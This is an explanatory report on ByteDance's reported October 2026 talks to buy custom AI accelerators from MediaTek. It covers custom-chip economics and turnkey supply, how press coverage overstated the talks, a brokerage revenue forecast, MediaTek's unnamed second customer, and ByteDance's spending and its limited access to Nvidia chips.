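# ByteDance's reported deal to buy custom data-center AI chips from MediaTek

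## Custom AI chips and how a company buys them

On 15 October 2026 Bloomberg reported that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was in advanced talks to buy custom data-center AI chips from MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer. Bloomberg cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report (Manoj, 2026, *ByteDance nears chip supply deal with MediaTek for data centres*). TechNode's *ByteDance nears deal to buy MediaTek’s custom AI chips for data centers* (2026) reported that the deal was not yet final and its volume was undisclosed.

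ByteDance is best known for TikTok, its short-video app, but it also runs Doubao, a chatbot, and Seedance, a model that generates video. It released Seedance 2.0 in China in February 2026 and then paused the global launch over copyright disputes with Hollywood studios and streaming platforms, The Information reported in March. ByteDance needs chips to supply the data-center computing time that each chatbot reply and generated video takes.

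MediaTek mainly designs smartphone chips. It has no factories, so it pays a foundry, a company such as TSMC or Samsung that manufactures chips designed by others, to make its products. MediaTek claims to have led the world in smartphone-processor shipments since late 2020, according to Peddie and Maher (2026) in *MediaTek expands from smartphones into AI infrastructure*. In February, MediaTek (2026) reported revenue of $19.1 billion for 2025, more than $10 billion of it from phones. The phone business has since shrunk because a memory shortage has made handsets more expensive. Phones brought in only 41% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, MediaTek (2026) told investors in July. Most of the rest came from a group that sells chips for televisions, Wi-Fi equipment, tablets and cars. Custom AI chips are a new line for MediaTek, which expected its first, for Google, to enter production in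 the fourth quarter of 2026.

### What a custom chip gains and what it gives up

An AI accelerator is a chip for training or running AI models. The best-known kind is the GPU, a general-purpose parallel processor that companies such as Nvidia sell to many customers. A custom AI chip, or ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit), is designed for a single customer's AI workloads and is not sold on the open market.

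GPUs and custom AI chips both spend most of their time multiplying large grids of numbers. A GPU has to do this for any model, in many number formats, and often for scientific simulation as well, so part of its area and power goes to circuits that a given customer rarely uses. Engineers who know which models a chip will run can leave those circuits out, settle on a few short number formats, and match the memory to the size of the models. The chip can then do the same work with less silicon and electricity. The buyer also avoids paying the GPU maker's profit margin, though it pays the design partner's instead. MediaTek, which sells custom chips, attributes demand for them to performance per watt and performance for the total cost of ownership, which includes power and upkeep as well as the purchase price. It did not say how much buyers save.

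A company that buys custom chips mainly loses flexibility, because engineers settle the design years before the chips arrive and AI models change in the meantime. Rick Tsai, MediaTek's chief executive, more or less conceded this in February, when an analyst asked which workloads the first chip would serve. He answered that one had to go back to the state of generative AI when the design began, and that things change.

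A company that switches to custom chips also gives up the software support of Nvidia's GPUs, which already run most AI code through CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. It has to write or commission a compiler, which translates models into the chip's instructions, along with libraries and debugging tools, and keep them all current as models change. Unlike GPUs, custom chips also have almost no resale market.

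These trade-offs differ between training, which sets a model's parameters, and inference, which runs the finished model to answer users. Training work shifts with every experiment, whereas a popular chatbot runs the same few models all day. Engineers can therefore know in advance what an inference chip will have to do, and a saving of a fraction of a cent recurs on every reply. The load has to be steady as well as large, because an idle chip costs nearly as much to own as a busy one. *ByteDance Is in Talks to Buy Iluvatar AI Chips, Sources Say* (Lv and Chen, 2026) reports that ByteDance has already split its supply chains for training and inference chips. The division is not strict, though. On MediaTek's earnings call in April, Tsai told analysts that either kind of work was secondary to the growth in total demand (MediaTek, 2026).

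The average cost of a custom chip falls as the order grows, because the design costs the same whether the customer orders a thousand chips or a million. The average cost per chip is *F*/*N* + *v*, where *F* is the fixed cost (engineers' pay, licences for ready-made circuit blocks, and the masks the foundry uses to print the circuit), *N* is the number of chips, and *v* is the cost of making each one. The figures below are illustrative and don't come from any company. They assume a fixed cost of $500 million, a manufacturing cost of $5,000 per chip, and a price of $9,000 for a GPU that does the same work.

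| Chips ordered | Design cost per chip | Manufacturing cost per chip | Total per chip | Compared with the GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 | $1,000 dearer |
| 350,000 | $1,429 | $5,000 | $6,429 | $2,571 cheaper |
| 1,000,000 | $500 | $5,000 | $5,500 | $3,500 cheaper |

On these numbers, the custom chip breaks even at 125,000 units, and doubling the design cost would double that threshold. The two smaller orders are realistic. Mo, Potkin and Pan (2026) report in *ByteDance developing AI chip, in manufacturing talks with Samsung, sources say* that ByteDance planned to make at least 100,000 units of its own inference chip in 2026 and hoped to work up to 350,000.

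### From architecture to installed server

A project starts with the architecture, which sets what operations the chip performs, how much memory it has, how fast data moves in and out, and how thousands of chips connect. Only the customer knows its plans for future models, so it sets at least the targets, and it can choose how much of the remaining work to do. Peddie and Maher describe two routes that MediaTek offers. In the first, the customer develops a specialized accelerator around NVLink Fusion, Nvidia's technology for linking other firms' chips into Nvidia's server racks. In the second, MediaTek takes responsibility for the complete accelerator, from its computing units and memory interfaces to the first tests of working silicon.

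In logic design, engineers turn the architecture into code that describes the circuit's behaviour. They write it in a hardware language and simulate it at length, because an error costs far less to fix at this stage than later. They also reuse tested blocks that the design partner owns, such as SerDes, the circuits that carry data between chips at high speed.

In physical design, engineers decide where billions of transistors and the wires between them will go on the silicon, and check timing, power and heat. The layout follows the rules of one foundry's process, so a customer that moves from TSMC to Samsung at this point has to redo much of the work. Few internet companies employ enough engineers for this step, and they hand it to a partner more often than any other.

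Tape-out is when the finished design goes to the foundry for manufacture. The foundry makes the masks, runs a first batch of wafers and returns sample chips. Engineers test these for faults and start moving software onto them. If they find a serious fault, they have to revise the layout and the foundry has to make a new set of masks. If the samples work, the foundry starts volume production.

The chips then need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside an AI chip and feeds it data quickly. Only a handful of companies make it. Advanced packaging joins several chips and memory stacks in one unit. TSMC's method, CoWoS, sets them side by side on a shared wiring layer, while Intel's EMIB places small silicon bridges only where two chips meet. Packaging can delay a project even when the chips are ready. *MediaTek’s AI bets diverge across markets* (Peddie, 2026) reports that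 TSMC's CoWoS capacity was still tight in December 2026 and that MediaTek now supports both methods. EMIB is the newer option and has its own risks. *MediaTek pins second ASIC project and customer to 2028* (Liu, 2026) reports that MediaTek's management had to answer rumours about EMIB yields, the share of packaged units that work, on the company's October earnings call.

Finally, the customer and its server makers mount the chips on boards, install the boards in racks, and connect power, cooling and networking. Some chip suppliers want this business too. David Ku, MediaTek's finance chief, said in April that the company was discussing whole racks with customers, but that its forecasts for 2026 and 2027 included no revenue from them.

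Tsai said in February that the process takes years but declined to say how many. The company's dated statements allow an estimate. In October 2025, he forecast revenue from a second accelerator project in 2028, according to Reuters' *Taiwan's MediaTek targets billions in AI accelerator chip revenue by 2027* (2025). In April 2026, MediaTek said that design was under way on what appears to be the same chip, and that mass production would start by the end of 2027. By November, the date had moved to the first quarter of 2028, Liu reported, though the company calls the project on track. Volume production is therefore due more than two years after the first public forecast and at least 20 months after design work began.

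The later steps go faster. An analyst on the April call described MediaTek's first accelerator as already taped out, and production was due in the fourth quarter, at least five months later. ByteDance's schedule for its own inference chip was even faster than that of the second MediaTek project. Mo and colleagues reported that ByteDance planned to have samples by the end of March 2026 and at least 100,000 units by the end of December. However, it was still negotiating with the manufacturer when the plan became public.

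A design started from scratch in October 2026 and developed at the same pace as MediaTek's second accelerator would probably not reach volume production before the end of 2028. ByteDance could receive chips much sooner only if the design was already under way when Bloomberg's story appeared or if MediaTek is adapting a design it already has.

### Design services and turnkey supply

A customer can pay a partner for engineering alone and sign its own contracts with the manufacturers. It can also buy finished chips from the partner, which then signs those contracts and handles manufacturing, packaging and parts. The industry calls this second arrangement turnkey supply. The engineering can be identical in both arrangements.

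| Step | With design services | With turnkey supply |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and logic design | Customer, partner or both | Customer, partner or both |
| Physical design and tape-out | Usually the partner | Usually the partner |
| Samples and volume production | Foundry, which the customer pays | Foundry, which the partner pays |
| HBM and packaging | Memory maker and packager, which the customer pays | Memory maker and packager, which the partner usually pays |
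| Installation | Customer and its server makers | Customer and its server makers |

Turnkey supply makes a partner's revenue look much larger for the same work. If the partner does all the design for the earlier illustrative order of a million chips, it bills about $500 million before profit for design services alone, or $5.5 billion for finished chips. Of that $5.5 billion, $5 billion passes through to the foundry, the packager and the memory maker. Adding a $300 million profit to either bill gives a profit margin of 38% on design services and 5% on turnkey supply.

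Real contracts fall between these extremes. The customer may, for instance, buy the HBM itself and hand it to the packager. Under international accounting standards, a company that controls goods before it passes them on books their full price as revenue, while one that arranges the sale books only its fee. In February, Ku told analysts that he attributed the profitability of MediaTek's custom chips to a mix of business models and accounting principles. In April he added that gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of the goods, would vary by project, while the size of the revenue would lift operating margin.

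MediaTek took in NT$168.06 billion ($5.17 billion) in the third quarter of 2026 and forecast growth of up to 32% for the fourth, mainly because of faster shipments of AI accelerators, according to Liu (2026) in *MediaTek raises ASIC outlook as fourth-quarter revenue could jump 32%*. That would raise quarterly revenue by as much as $1.7 billion. New smart-device chips account for some of the growth, but design fees alone could hardly produce an increase that large.

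Turnkey supply also requires the partner to pay for wafers and parts before the customer pays for chips. In July MediaTek's board approved a $5 billion financing budget, partly to secure supply capacity. Peddie writes that a syndicated loan Bloomberg reported in December would provide working capital for the custom-chip business.

Much of what the customer buys is access to manufacturing capacity. MediaTek orders advanced wafers for both phones and data centers, and it says it also coordinates memory and substrates, the boards on which packaged chips sit. ByteDance has hired a partner for this reason before. Chen (2026) reports in *ByteDance targets early next year for next-generation CPU* that the company is working with the US chipmaker Qualcomm on a CPU, a server's general processor, both to speed up development and to help secure foundry capacity.

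A customer that gains experience may want to take over some of its partner's work and deal with the foundry directly, which the industry calls customer-owned tooling. Analysts raised this possibility on the February and April calls. Tsai answered in February that companies use partners while a market is growing fast and go alone only once it has matured. He has an obvious interest in that view, though the shortage of wafers and packaging gives it some support.

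Bloomberg's account of the ByteDance talks sounds more like turnkey supply than design services. 杨 (2026) writes in *消息称字节跳动洽谈采购联发科 AI 芯片用于数据中心*, a Chinese-language summary of the story, that MediaTek would supply a still undecided number of chips that it tailors to the customer's platform. But press accounts use these terms loosely. The same summary mentions a purchase of millions of units in ByteDance's dealings with Qualcomm over AI chips, whereas Yu (2026), in *Qualcomm, ByteDance talks signal new phase in China AI chip diversification*, refers to custom chip-design services. If a dollar figure for the MediaTek deal emerges without the terms, it will reveal little about MediaTek's share of the design.

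## What was reported about ByteDance and MediaTek, and what followed

Bloomberg ran its story under the headline "ByteDance in Talks to Secure MediaTek AI Chips for Data Centers". 杨 summarised it the next day for the Chinese technology site DoNews, writing that if the talks succeeded, ByteDance might become the second-largest customer of MediaTek's custom-chip business, after Google's parent company, Alphabet. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the number of chips was still undecided.

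Bloomberg also reported that ByteDance can't buy Nvidia's best chips, that Huawei and other Chinese makers can't cover all its needs, and that ByteDance had already struck a similar deal with Qualcomm. It said US export rules permit such deals as long as the computing power stays under certain thresholds. According to the story, MediaTek wanted a large order that would make it less dependent on phones.

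Journalists use "advanced talks" for anything from a finished contract awaiting signatures to a negotiation with its main terms still open. The undecided volume suggests these talks were closer to the second. The cost of a custom chip depends heavily on the size of the order, so the two companies probably couldn't have set a single price before agreeing on the volume. They may have agreed on different prices for different volumes.

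Neither 杨 nor TechNode gives a price, delivery date, foundry or performance figure. Neither says whether the chip is for training or inference, how much of the design ByteDance would do itself, or whether the data centers are in China or abroad. Bloomberg's sources probably did not supply these details, since a summary would be very unlikely to leave out a price.

The sources could work for either company, a supplier or a bank, and some would have had reasons to talk. ByteDance deals with several chip designers at once, so news of one supplier may help it bargain with the others. MediaTek's shares had been falling for days. This is a reason to wait for independent confirmation before treating the talks as established, though it doesn't make the story wrong. Reuters did not provide that confirmation. Manoj wrote for the agency that it could not immediately verify the story, but this is weak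 evidence either way, because a news agency has little time to reach its own sources before it relays a rival's report.

### How "advanced talks" became an order

Most outlets that picked up the story added no reporting of their own, but some stated the claim more firmly than Bloomberg had. TechNode kept Bloomberg's caution. 황 (2026), in *[글로벌 특징주] 바이트댄스, 미디어텍과 데이터센터 반도체 공급 계약 임박*, a South Korean version that an AI model translated from Bloomberg's text and a journalist checked, said ByteDance was about to sign. The headline of CFi's *字节跳动接近敲定联发科AI数据中心芯片大单* (2026), from a Chinese financial news site, said ByteDance was close to finalising a "big order", although nobody had reported the order's size. The article itself kept the condition "if the deal is reached".

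In the English-language article *TikTok owner ByteDance in advanced talks to buy custom AI chips*, Sunil (2026) first described the talks but then wrote that the deal "will make" ByteDance MediaTek's second major custom-chip customer.

The largest jump came in Taiwan on 16 October. The headline of 卓's (2026) article in the newspaper Liberty Times, *焦點股》聯發科：接獲字節跳動ASIC大單！股價終止連7跌*, translates as "MediaTek: receives big ByteDance ASIC order! Shares end seven-day fall" and presents the order as settled. 卓 is more careful in the opening sentence, writing first that MediaTek has reportedly received an order and then, citing foreign media, that the companies are close to an agreement.

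A few hours later, the news site Newtalk published *台積2奈米需求強勁 聯發科拚字節跳動大單挹注* (蘇, 2026), a round-up of stock tips. 蘇 quotes an analyst, 紀緯明, as describing a rumoured deal that was close. But further down, in the list of individual stocks, 蘇 writes that ByteDance and MediaTek had already agreed, and gives a start date, a design schedule and a revenue figure. The entry ends by recommending the shares at around their moving average.

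Neither 卓 nor 蘇 cites a source at either company, a contract or a stock-exchange filing for the firmer version. Both articles appeared little more than a day after Bloomberg's story and draw on that story and the same brokerage forecast, so they aren't separate confirmation that ByteDance has placed an order.

In 杨's and TechNode's summaries, ByteDance would be the second-largest customer. Sunil, CFi and 卓 instead call it the second major customer, which sounds like the second to sign. The two are easy to confuse when a company has announced only one customer, but the second-largest customer can be the third or fourth to sign if only one other customer buys more. When MediaTek confirmed a second customer two weeks later, readers who had seen "second major customer" had good reason to assume it was ByteDance.

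The Taiwanese articles also include details missing from the summaries of Bloomberg's story. 卓 writes that the cooperation covers chip design and turnkey supply. 蘇 narrows the design part to back-end work, meaning physical design and the steps around it. If that is right, ByteDance or another partner would write the logic, and MediaTek would lay out the chip, get it made and deliver it finished. This is plausible because ByteDance has been designing its own inference chip. But 卓 attributes the turnkey arrangement only to unnamed foreign media, and 蘇 gives no source for the back-end detail, which may well have come from the brokerage.

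### The brokerage's timetable and its $20–25 billion

卓 identifies the forecaster only as a US brokerage, using the Taiwanese press's stock phrase for American investment firms, and 蘇 repeats the numbers without mentioning a brokerage. The firm's name remains unknown, so readers can't judge its record or its contacts at MediaTek.

According to 卓, the brokerage thinks MediaTek may start developing an AI inference chip with ByteDance in the first half of 2027. It expects tape-out in the first half of 2028 and the first revenue from volume production in early 2029.

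The schedule is believable but leaves little slack. Early 2029 is about 22 months after the middle of the first window, and MediaTek's dated statements imply a minimum of 20 months for its second accelerator. A serious fault in the sample chips could push revenue into the second half of 2029.

If the brokerage's dates are right, ByteDance would be paying for a chip that nobody has begun to design, and the deal would not ease its shortage of computing power in 2027 or 2028. The phrase "talks to buy chips" suggests an existing product that could be delivered within months, and Bloomberg strengthens that impression by describing a Chinese company short of computing power. But neither 卓 nor 杨 mentions an existing design that could bring delivery forward.

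The revenue estimate is one multiplication. The brokerage assumes demand of 1 million chips a year at an average price of $20,000 to $25,000:

1,000,000 × $20,000 = $20 billion

1,000,000 × $25,000 = $25 billion

To get from this sum to $20–25 billion of revenue for MediaTek in 2029, several things have to hold:

- **The companies sign, and the sale stays legal.** US rules would have to allow a Taiwanese company to supply this chip to ByteDance in 2029, more than two years after the forecast.
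- **ByteDance wants a million chips a year.** Bloomberg's sources gave no number. The figure is large beside ByteDance's plans for its own inference chip but small beside the millions of chips that Bloomberg reported in the Qualcomm deal.
- **MediaTek delivers a full year's worth in the first year.** This is the most doubtful step, because production of a new chip usually starts slowly and the brokerage itself has revenue only beginning in early 2029.
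- **The price holds.** It covers both the advanced logic silicon and the high-bandwidth memory, and nobody can know in 2026 what that memory will cost in 2029.
- **MediaTek buys the memory and resells it.** The brokerage expects ByteDance to need help with procuring memory and substrates as well as with manufacturing and packaging. For that reason it puts the revenue per chip above what MediaTek earns on Google's accelerator, the TPU.
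- **The wafers, packaging and memory are available.** All three were scarce in 2026.

Changing only the number of chips delivered in 2029 changes the result a great deal:

| Chips delivered in 2029 | Revenue at $20,000 each | Revenue at $25,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (ByteDance's 2026 plan for its own chip) | $2 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 350,000 (the higher volume it hoped for) | $7 billion | $8.75 billion |
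| 500,000 (a steady climb from zero to the full rate over the year) | $10 billion | $12.5 billion |
| 1,000,000 (the brokerage's assumption) | $20 billion | $25 billion |

Who buys the memory matters nearly as much. If, as an illustration, memory and substrates made up 40% of the price and ByteDance bought them itself, MediaTek's revenue would drop to $12–15 billion for the same million chips.

The full estimate would also match or exceed MediaTek's current annual revenue, which is about $21 billion at its third-quarter rate. For ByteDance, it would be 29% to 36% of the $70 billion it was considering as its 2026 capital budget. ByteDance is large enough to afford the order, but it would be committing a large share of its spending to a first-generation chip from a supplier that began shipping its first AI accelerator only in September.

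The estimate also gives little indication of profit. TelecomLead's *MediaTek Q3 2026 Revenue Rises 18.3% to NT$168 Billion* (2026) puts MediaTek's operating margin at 16.1%. At that margin, $20 billion in revenue would produce about $3.2 billion in operating profit, but turnkey sales normally have lower margins.

The brokerage's figures are best read as a scenario showing investors how big the deal could get. 卓 presents the million chips as an assumption, but 蘇's list of stocks omits it and gives only the $20–25 billion figure.

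### The second customer on the October call

MediaTek held its third-quarter earnings call on 30 October, fifteen days after Bloomberg's story. In his prepared remarks on 31 July, Rick Tsai had said that MediaTek was deepening its engagements with "several customers" and that he believed more design wins would follow, but the company did not announce a second customer for its AI accelerators at that time (MediaTek).

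TelecomLead reported on 2 November that MediaTek had now confirmed a second customer for custom AI accelerators, with the first revenue expected in 2028, but had not disclosed the customer's identity or the contract's value or volume. Liu also gives 2028 and adds that Tsai and David Ku addressed market rumours about who the customer was. Morningstar's *2454*, an investment-research report named after MediaTek's stock code, also described the second customer as confirmed. Reuters' *Chip designer MediaTek says AI demand growth will continue ‘for sure’* (2026), a list of points from the call, mentions neither a second customer nor ByteDance. The customer's existence is still fairly certain, because three outlets agree on it.

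Liu says MediaTek's second accelerator, which is also due in 2028, is a new generation for its existing major customer, Google. The second customer is a different company.

The evidence on who the customer is comes from weaker sources. The most directly relevant to ByteDance is *聯發科Q4怎麼看？* (2026), published on 12 November by the Taiwanese broadcaster 三立新聞網. Its summary of the views of 蔡慶龍, an analyst at an investment advisory firm, refers to "第二家非中國客戶", which can mean "a second customer, which is not Chinese" or "the second of the non-Chinese customers". Either meaning rules out ByteDance as this customer, but the second would leave room for a Chinese customer that MediaTek or the analyst counts separately. 三立新聞網 does not attribute the description to MediaTek, and no other outlet covering the call reports it. Still, the ByteDance story was two weeks old when MediaTek's Tsai and Ku addressed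 the rumours, and saying the customer was not Chinese would have been a natural way to respond to it.

An older rumour named Meta, the owner of Facebook, as a MediaTek customer. On 2 July DIGITIMES's *無懼高通！ 聯發科左手猛攻TPU、右手開拓ASIC「第二家客戶」* (2026) reported that MediaTek was developing business with a second custom-chip customer, in addition to Google. 赵 relayed the story for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn in *报道：联发科ASIC拿下谷歌以外“第二大客户”，预计为Meta*, and wrote that the industry widely expected the customer to be Meta. According to that account's supply-chain sources, MediaTek and Meta were working mainly on an AI accelerator. Meta already had an accelerator programme with Broadcom and processor projects with Arm and Qualcomm, but these had not interrupted its work with MediaTek.

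The Meta story also became more definite as it was retold. 赵's headline describes MediaTek winning Meta as a customer, but the text discusses what would follow "if" it finally did. One reason for doubt, 赵 reports, is that people in the chip-design industry considered Meta's approach scattered, with repeated changes to its in-house chip plans. On 31 July, weeks after the DIGITIMES report, MediaTek was still claiming only engagements.

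A third name is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The US brokerage compared the ByteDance arrangement to MediaTek's cooperation with xAI, as if that cooperation were common knowledge. MediaTek did not mention xAI in its July remarks, and neither TelecomLead nor Reuters mentions it in covering the October call. The evidence for an xAI project is therefore a passing remark by an unnamed brokerage in a Taiwanese newspaper. If the project is real, xAI is as good a candidate for the second customer as Meta, since it is American and, according to the brokerage, has MediaTek procure parts for it. The comparison is hard to reconcile with 卓's own article, which calls ByteDance MediaTek's second large cloud customer after Google. Both statements can be true only if xAI doesn't count as a large cloud company or has not yet placed an order.

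Several explanations could reconcile the October talks with the November confirmation. The simplest is that MediaTek signed a different company and was still negotiating with ByteDance, which would become its third customer or a later one. This fits the "non-Chinese" description and the July rumours. It also fits Bloomberg's original wording, since ByteDance could sign third and still buy more than every customer except Alphabet.

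ByteDance could also be the second customer, since talks that were advanced on 15 October might have produced a contract by 30 October. MediaTek expected revenue in 2028 and the brokerage expected it in early 2029, but this difference is only weak evidence against ByteDance. The brokerage was dating revenue from volume production. A customer that reaches tape-out in the first half of 2028 may owe MediaTek for engineering work before then, and MediaTek could book those fees in 2028. Even without the fees, late 2028 and early 2029 are only weeks apart, and the brokerage was guessing. The word "non-Chinese" is stronger evidence against ByteDance. If ByteDance is the customer, either the analyst or 三立新聞網 made a mistake in using it.

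Alternatively, the talks may have collapsed, shrunk in scope or moved to an earlier schedule after Bloomberg's story. There is no direct evidence for any of these. The arrival of another customer would not by itself have ended the negotiations, but ByteDance would have had to compete with that customer for MediaTek's engineers and its share of wafers and packaging.

The second customer is probably not ByteDance. This conclusion depends heavily on one analyst's phrase, and a transcript of the 30 October question-and-answer session could overturn it. Meta is the most likely candidate, but only because the rumours about it are older and more detailed than those about xAI. Whoever the customer is, MediaTek's confirmation should not count as confirmation of the ByteDance deal.

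### The share price and the companies' silence

MediaTek's shares fell for a seventh day in a row on 15 October, the day of Bloomberg's story. By 9:51 the next morning they had risen 3.24% to NT$4,300, 卓 reported, under a headline that linked the end of the losing streak to the ByteDance order. That link is uncertain, because Manoj's item was circulating by mid-morning in Taipei on the 15th and the shares still closed lower, even though investors had hours of trading to react. The wider Taiwanese market also rebounded by more than 440 points on the morning of the 16th, Newtalk reported. The brokerage's $20–25 billion figure may have impressed buyers more than the original story did, but one morning's price isn't enough to separate these causes.

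MediaTek's shares fell another 3.2% on 30 October, before the company released its results, according to Reuters. They were still up 174% for the year, against 56% for Taiwan's benchmark index, so investors had priced in considerable success in AI chips with or without ByteDance.

At least one analyst responded more to MediaTek's confirmed business than to its reported talks with ByteDance. Phelix Lee of Morningstar raised his valuation of MediaTek by 38% on 3 November, citing the second customer and progress in selling whole racks. He had left it unchanged on 1 September, after Nvidia announced an investment in MediaTek. Morningstar's archive lists no note from him between those dates, so he seems not to have written one about the ByteDance story.

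The accounts by 杨, TechNode, Manoj, 卓 and 蘇 contain no on-the-record comment about the talks from either company, and none quotes an official in Washington, Beijing or Taipei. Coverage of the negotiations seems to have stopped on 16 October. TelecomLead, Morningstar and 三立新聞網 all wrote about MediaTek's AI business in November without reporting a signing or a denial, though either could have passed with little notice.

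MediaTek's silence about ByteDance is weak evidence for or against a deal. In prepared remarks in July, Tsai identified Google, an established customer, only as "a major US CSP customer" (CSP means cloud service provider). MediaTek would probably not name ByteDance either, whether the contract was signed, still under negotiation or abandoned.

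## ByteDance's AI spending and its supply of Nvidia and Chinese chips

ByteDance can pay for more AI chips than it can get. The US government limits what Nvidia may sell to it, the Chinese government limits which of those chips it may install, and Chinese chipmakers can't yet make enough to cover the difference. This shortage is probably a stronger motive for the MediaTek talks than the savings from a custom chip.

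### Spending plans, profit and the September loan

Reported figures for ByteDance's 2026 capital spending rose as much as threefold in five months. *ByteDance Plans RMB 160 Billion in Capital Spending for 2026* (Pandaily, 2025), drawing on the Financial Times, put the first plan at 160 billion yuan (about $23 billion), half of it for AI chips. On 9 May, *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) put the plan at more than 200 billion yuan ($30 billion). One of Feng's sources attributed the increase to the company's growing commitment to AI and rising memory chip prices. On 27 May, *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (Bloomberg, 2026) reported that the company was discussing as much as $70 billion.

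The May reports may well count different things, since a company rarely more than doubles its budget in 18 days. The 2025 figures also suggest a difference in what is counted. Pandaily describes the first plan, for 160 billion yuan, as a further increase, but FeedBagel's *ByteDance Plans $70B AI Infrastructure Spend for 2026* puts 2025 spending at roughly $25 billion, which would make that plan a small cut. The larger figures may include items that the smaller ones leave out, such as data centers abroad.

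The $70 billion is also the top of a range under discussion. According to *ByteDance Proposes $70 B AI Capex, Amplifying Competition with Microsoft*, ByteDance reviews its preliminary figures every quarter and could raise spending to $100 billion in 2027 if economic conditions are favourable. 杨 repeated both figures in October, still describing them as possibilities.

| Item | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
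| Capital spending in 2025 | About $25 billion | Past spending, from press accounts |
| Capital spending in 2026, first version | 160 billion yuan (about $23 billion) | Plan, later raised |
| Capital spending in 2026, May version | More than 200 billion yuan ($30 billion) | Plan |
| Capital spending in 2026, upper figure | Up to $70 billion | Under discussion |
| Capital spending in 2027 | Up to $100 billion | Possibility, dependent on conditions |
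| Profit in 2025 | About $50 billion | Past result, from unnamed sources |
| Profit in the first half of 2026 | $20 billion | Past result, from unnamed sources |
| Loan in September 2026 | $29.6 billion | Banks committed, contract unsigned on 3 September |

Bloomberg's sources said that ByteDance would pay for much of the spending out of its 2025 profit. The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending* reported that profit fell by a single-digit percentage in the first half of 2026. Revenue rose about 30% to $120 billion over the same six months, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s first-half net profit reportedly fell to $20 billion* (2026), with much of the growth coming from TikTok's advertising and e-commerce outside China.

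If ByteDance earns as much in the second half of 2026 as in the first, its profit for the year will be $40 billion. Adding the $29.6 billion loan gives $69.6 billion, just under the $70 billion at the top of the spending range. The match is partly coincidence, since profit is only a rough guide to available cash and ByteDance can spend the loan on anything. Still, it shows that the company can afford $70 billion for one year. Spending $100 billion in 2027 would require faster profit growth or much more debt.

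Lenders seem comfortable with the risk. Dina (2026) reports in *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia’s second-biggest loan this year* that ByteDance first sought $20 billion and banks offered more than $30 billion. The loan runs for three years, with an option to extend it to five. ByteDance pays 0.68 percentage points above SOFR, the benchmark rate for overnight dollar borrowing, compared with 0.85 points on its previous offshore loan. On $29.6 billion, the lower rate saves about $50 million a year.

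The December plan allocated half of ByteDance's budget to AI chips. At that proportion, a $70 billion budget would include $35 billion a year for them. The US brokerage's forecast of $20–25 billion for MediaTek in 2029 would be 57% to 71% of that. For the forecast to hold, either ByteDance's budget must keep growing until 2029 or MediaTek must displace most of ByteDance's other chip suppliers.

### Why most of the demand is for inference

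Doubao had reached 345 million users by May 2026, according to FeedBagel, which doesn't say how often they used it. Doubao's user count is a poor measure of ByteDance's computing demand because it leaves out Seedance, and generating a short video takes far more computing than answering a typed question. ByteDance also sells AI computing to other companies through its cloud business, which TechNode describes as expanding.

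Most of this work is inference. Li Yuxuan, who heads AI infrastructure technology at the Chinese AI company ModelBest, said that internet companies need much more capacity for inference than for training, but that inference demands much less of each chip. *ByteDance Seeks to Buy More Chinese AI Chips*, by Lv and Chen, quotes both Li and Wang Zhan, co-chief executive of the chip company Sunrise, who pointed to a surge in demand for tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, as new models and AI agents spread. Wang sells inference chips and has a reason to talk up the market, but ByteDance's purchases fit this account.

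### Nvidia chips in mainland China

ByteDance bought more Nvidia chips in 2025 than any other Chinese company, three people with direct knowledge of its purchases told The Information. It was stockpiling them because it feared that Washington would suddenly cut off supply. Chinese regulators acted first and barred it from using Nvidia chips in new data centers, according to two of its employees, which left it with chips it couldn't install. Catenaa's *China Blocks ByteDance From Buying Nvidia Chips* (2025) dates The Information's report to 26 November 2025. Catenaa's headline describes a ban on buying, but the reported ban was on using the chips in new data centers, so ByteDance could presumably keep running the Nvidia chips in its older ones.

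In August 2025 Chinese regulators asked firms in the country to halt new orders of Nvidia AI chips, according to Catenaa. In September the Cyberspace Administration of China told companies including Alibaba to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). Nvidia had designed the 6000D, a workstation chip that can also do AI work, to avoid triggering US restrictions. MediaTek could face the same problem, since Beijing can still block a chip that complies with US rules.

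ByteDance nevertheless planned for a change of policy. *TikTok owner ByteDance to reportedly purchase $14 billion worth of Nvidia AI* describes a plan to spend 100 billion yuan in 2026 on the H200, a more powerful Nvidia GPU that Washington had just agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy. The plan depended on Beijing's consent. The planned amount is hard to reconcile with Pandaily's figures, which imply 80 billion yuan for AI chips from all suppliers.

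According to TRT World, the H200 has roughly six times the performance of the H20, previously the best AI chip that Nvidia could sell in China. Huawei and other Chinese companies had chips that rivaled the H20 but lagged far behind the H200.

Beijing's position on the H200 then shifted several times. Early in 2026 it authorized Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance to buy 400,000 chips, according to ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, but the companies did not place orders under those approvals. Officials were also considering a rule that would tie every H200 order to a quota of Chinese chips. In May, Feng wrote that Beijing had not yet allowed companies to import the H200. The earlier authorization may have carried conditions that no buyer had met.

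By then, the US was no longer blocking ByteDance from buying Nvidia's H200 chips. TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Approves NVIDIA H200 Sales to 10 Chinese Firms* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, listed ByteDance among about ten companies that had US approval on 14 May, though none had received any chips.

On 8 July The Information reported that China would let its largest AI firms buy fewer than 200,000 H200s in total, less than half of what they had asked for. According to Trivium China's *Beijing rations Nvidia H200 chips to its top AI firms* (2026), companies could use the chips only for training, with inference left to Chinese processors, and only on public data, which excludes information about Chinese customers. Under these terms, ByteDance could use H200s to train the next version of Doubao but not to answer users' queries.

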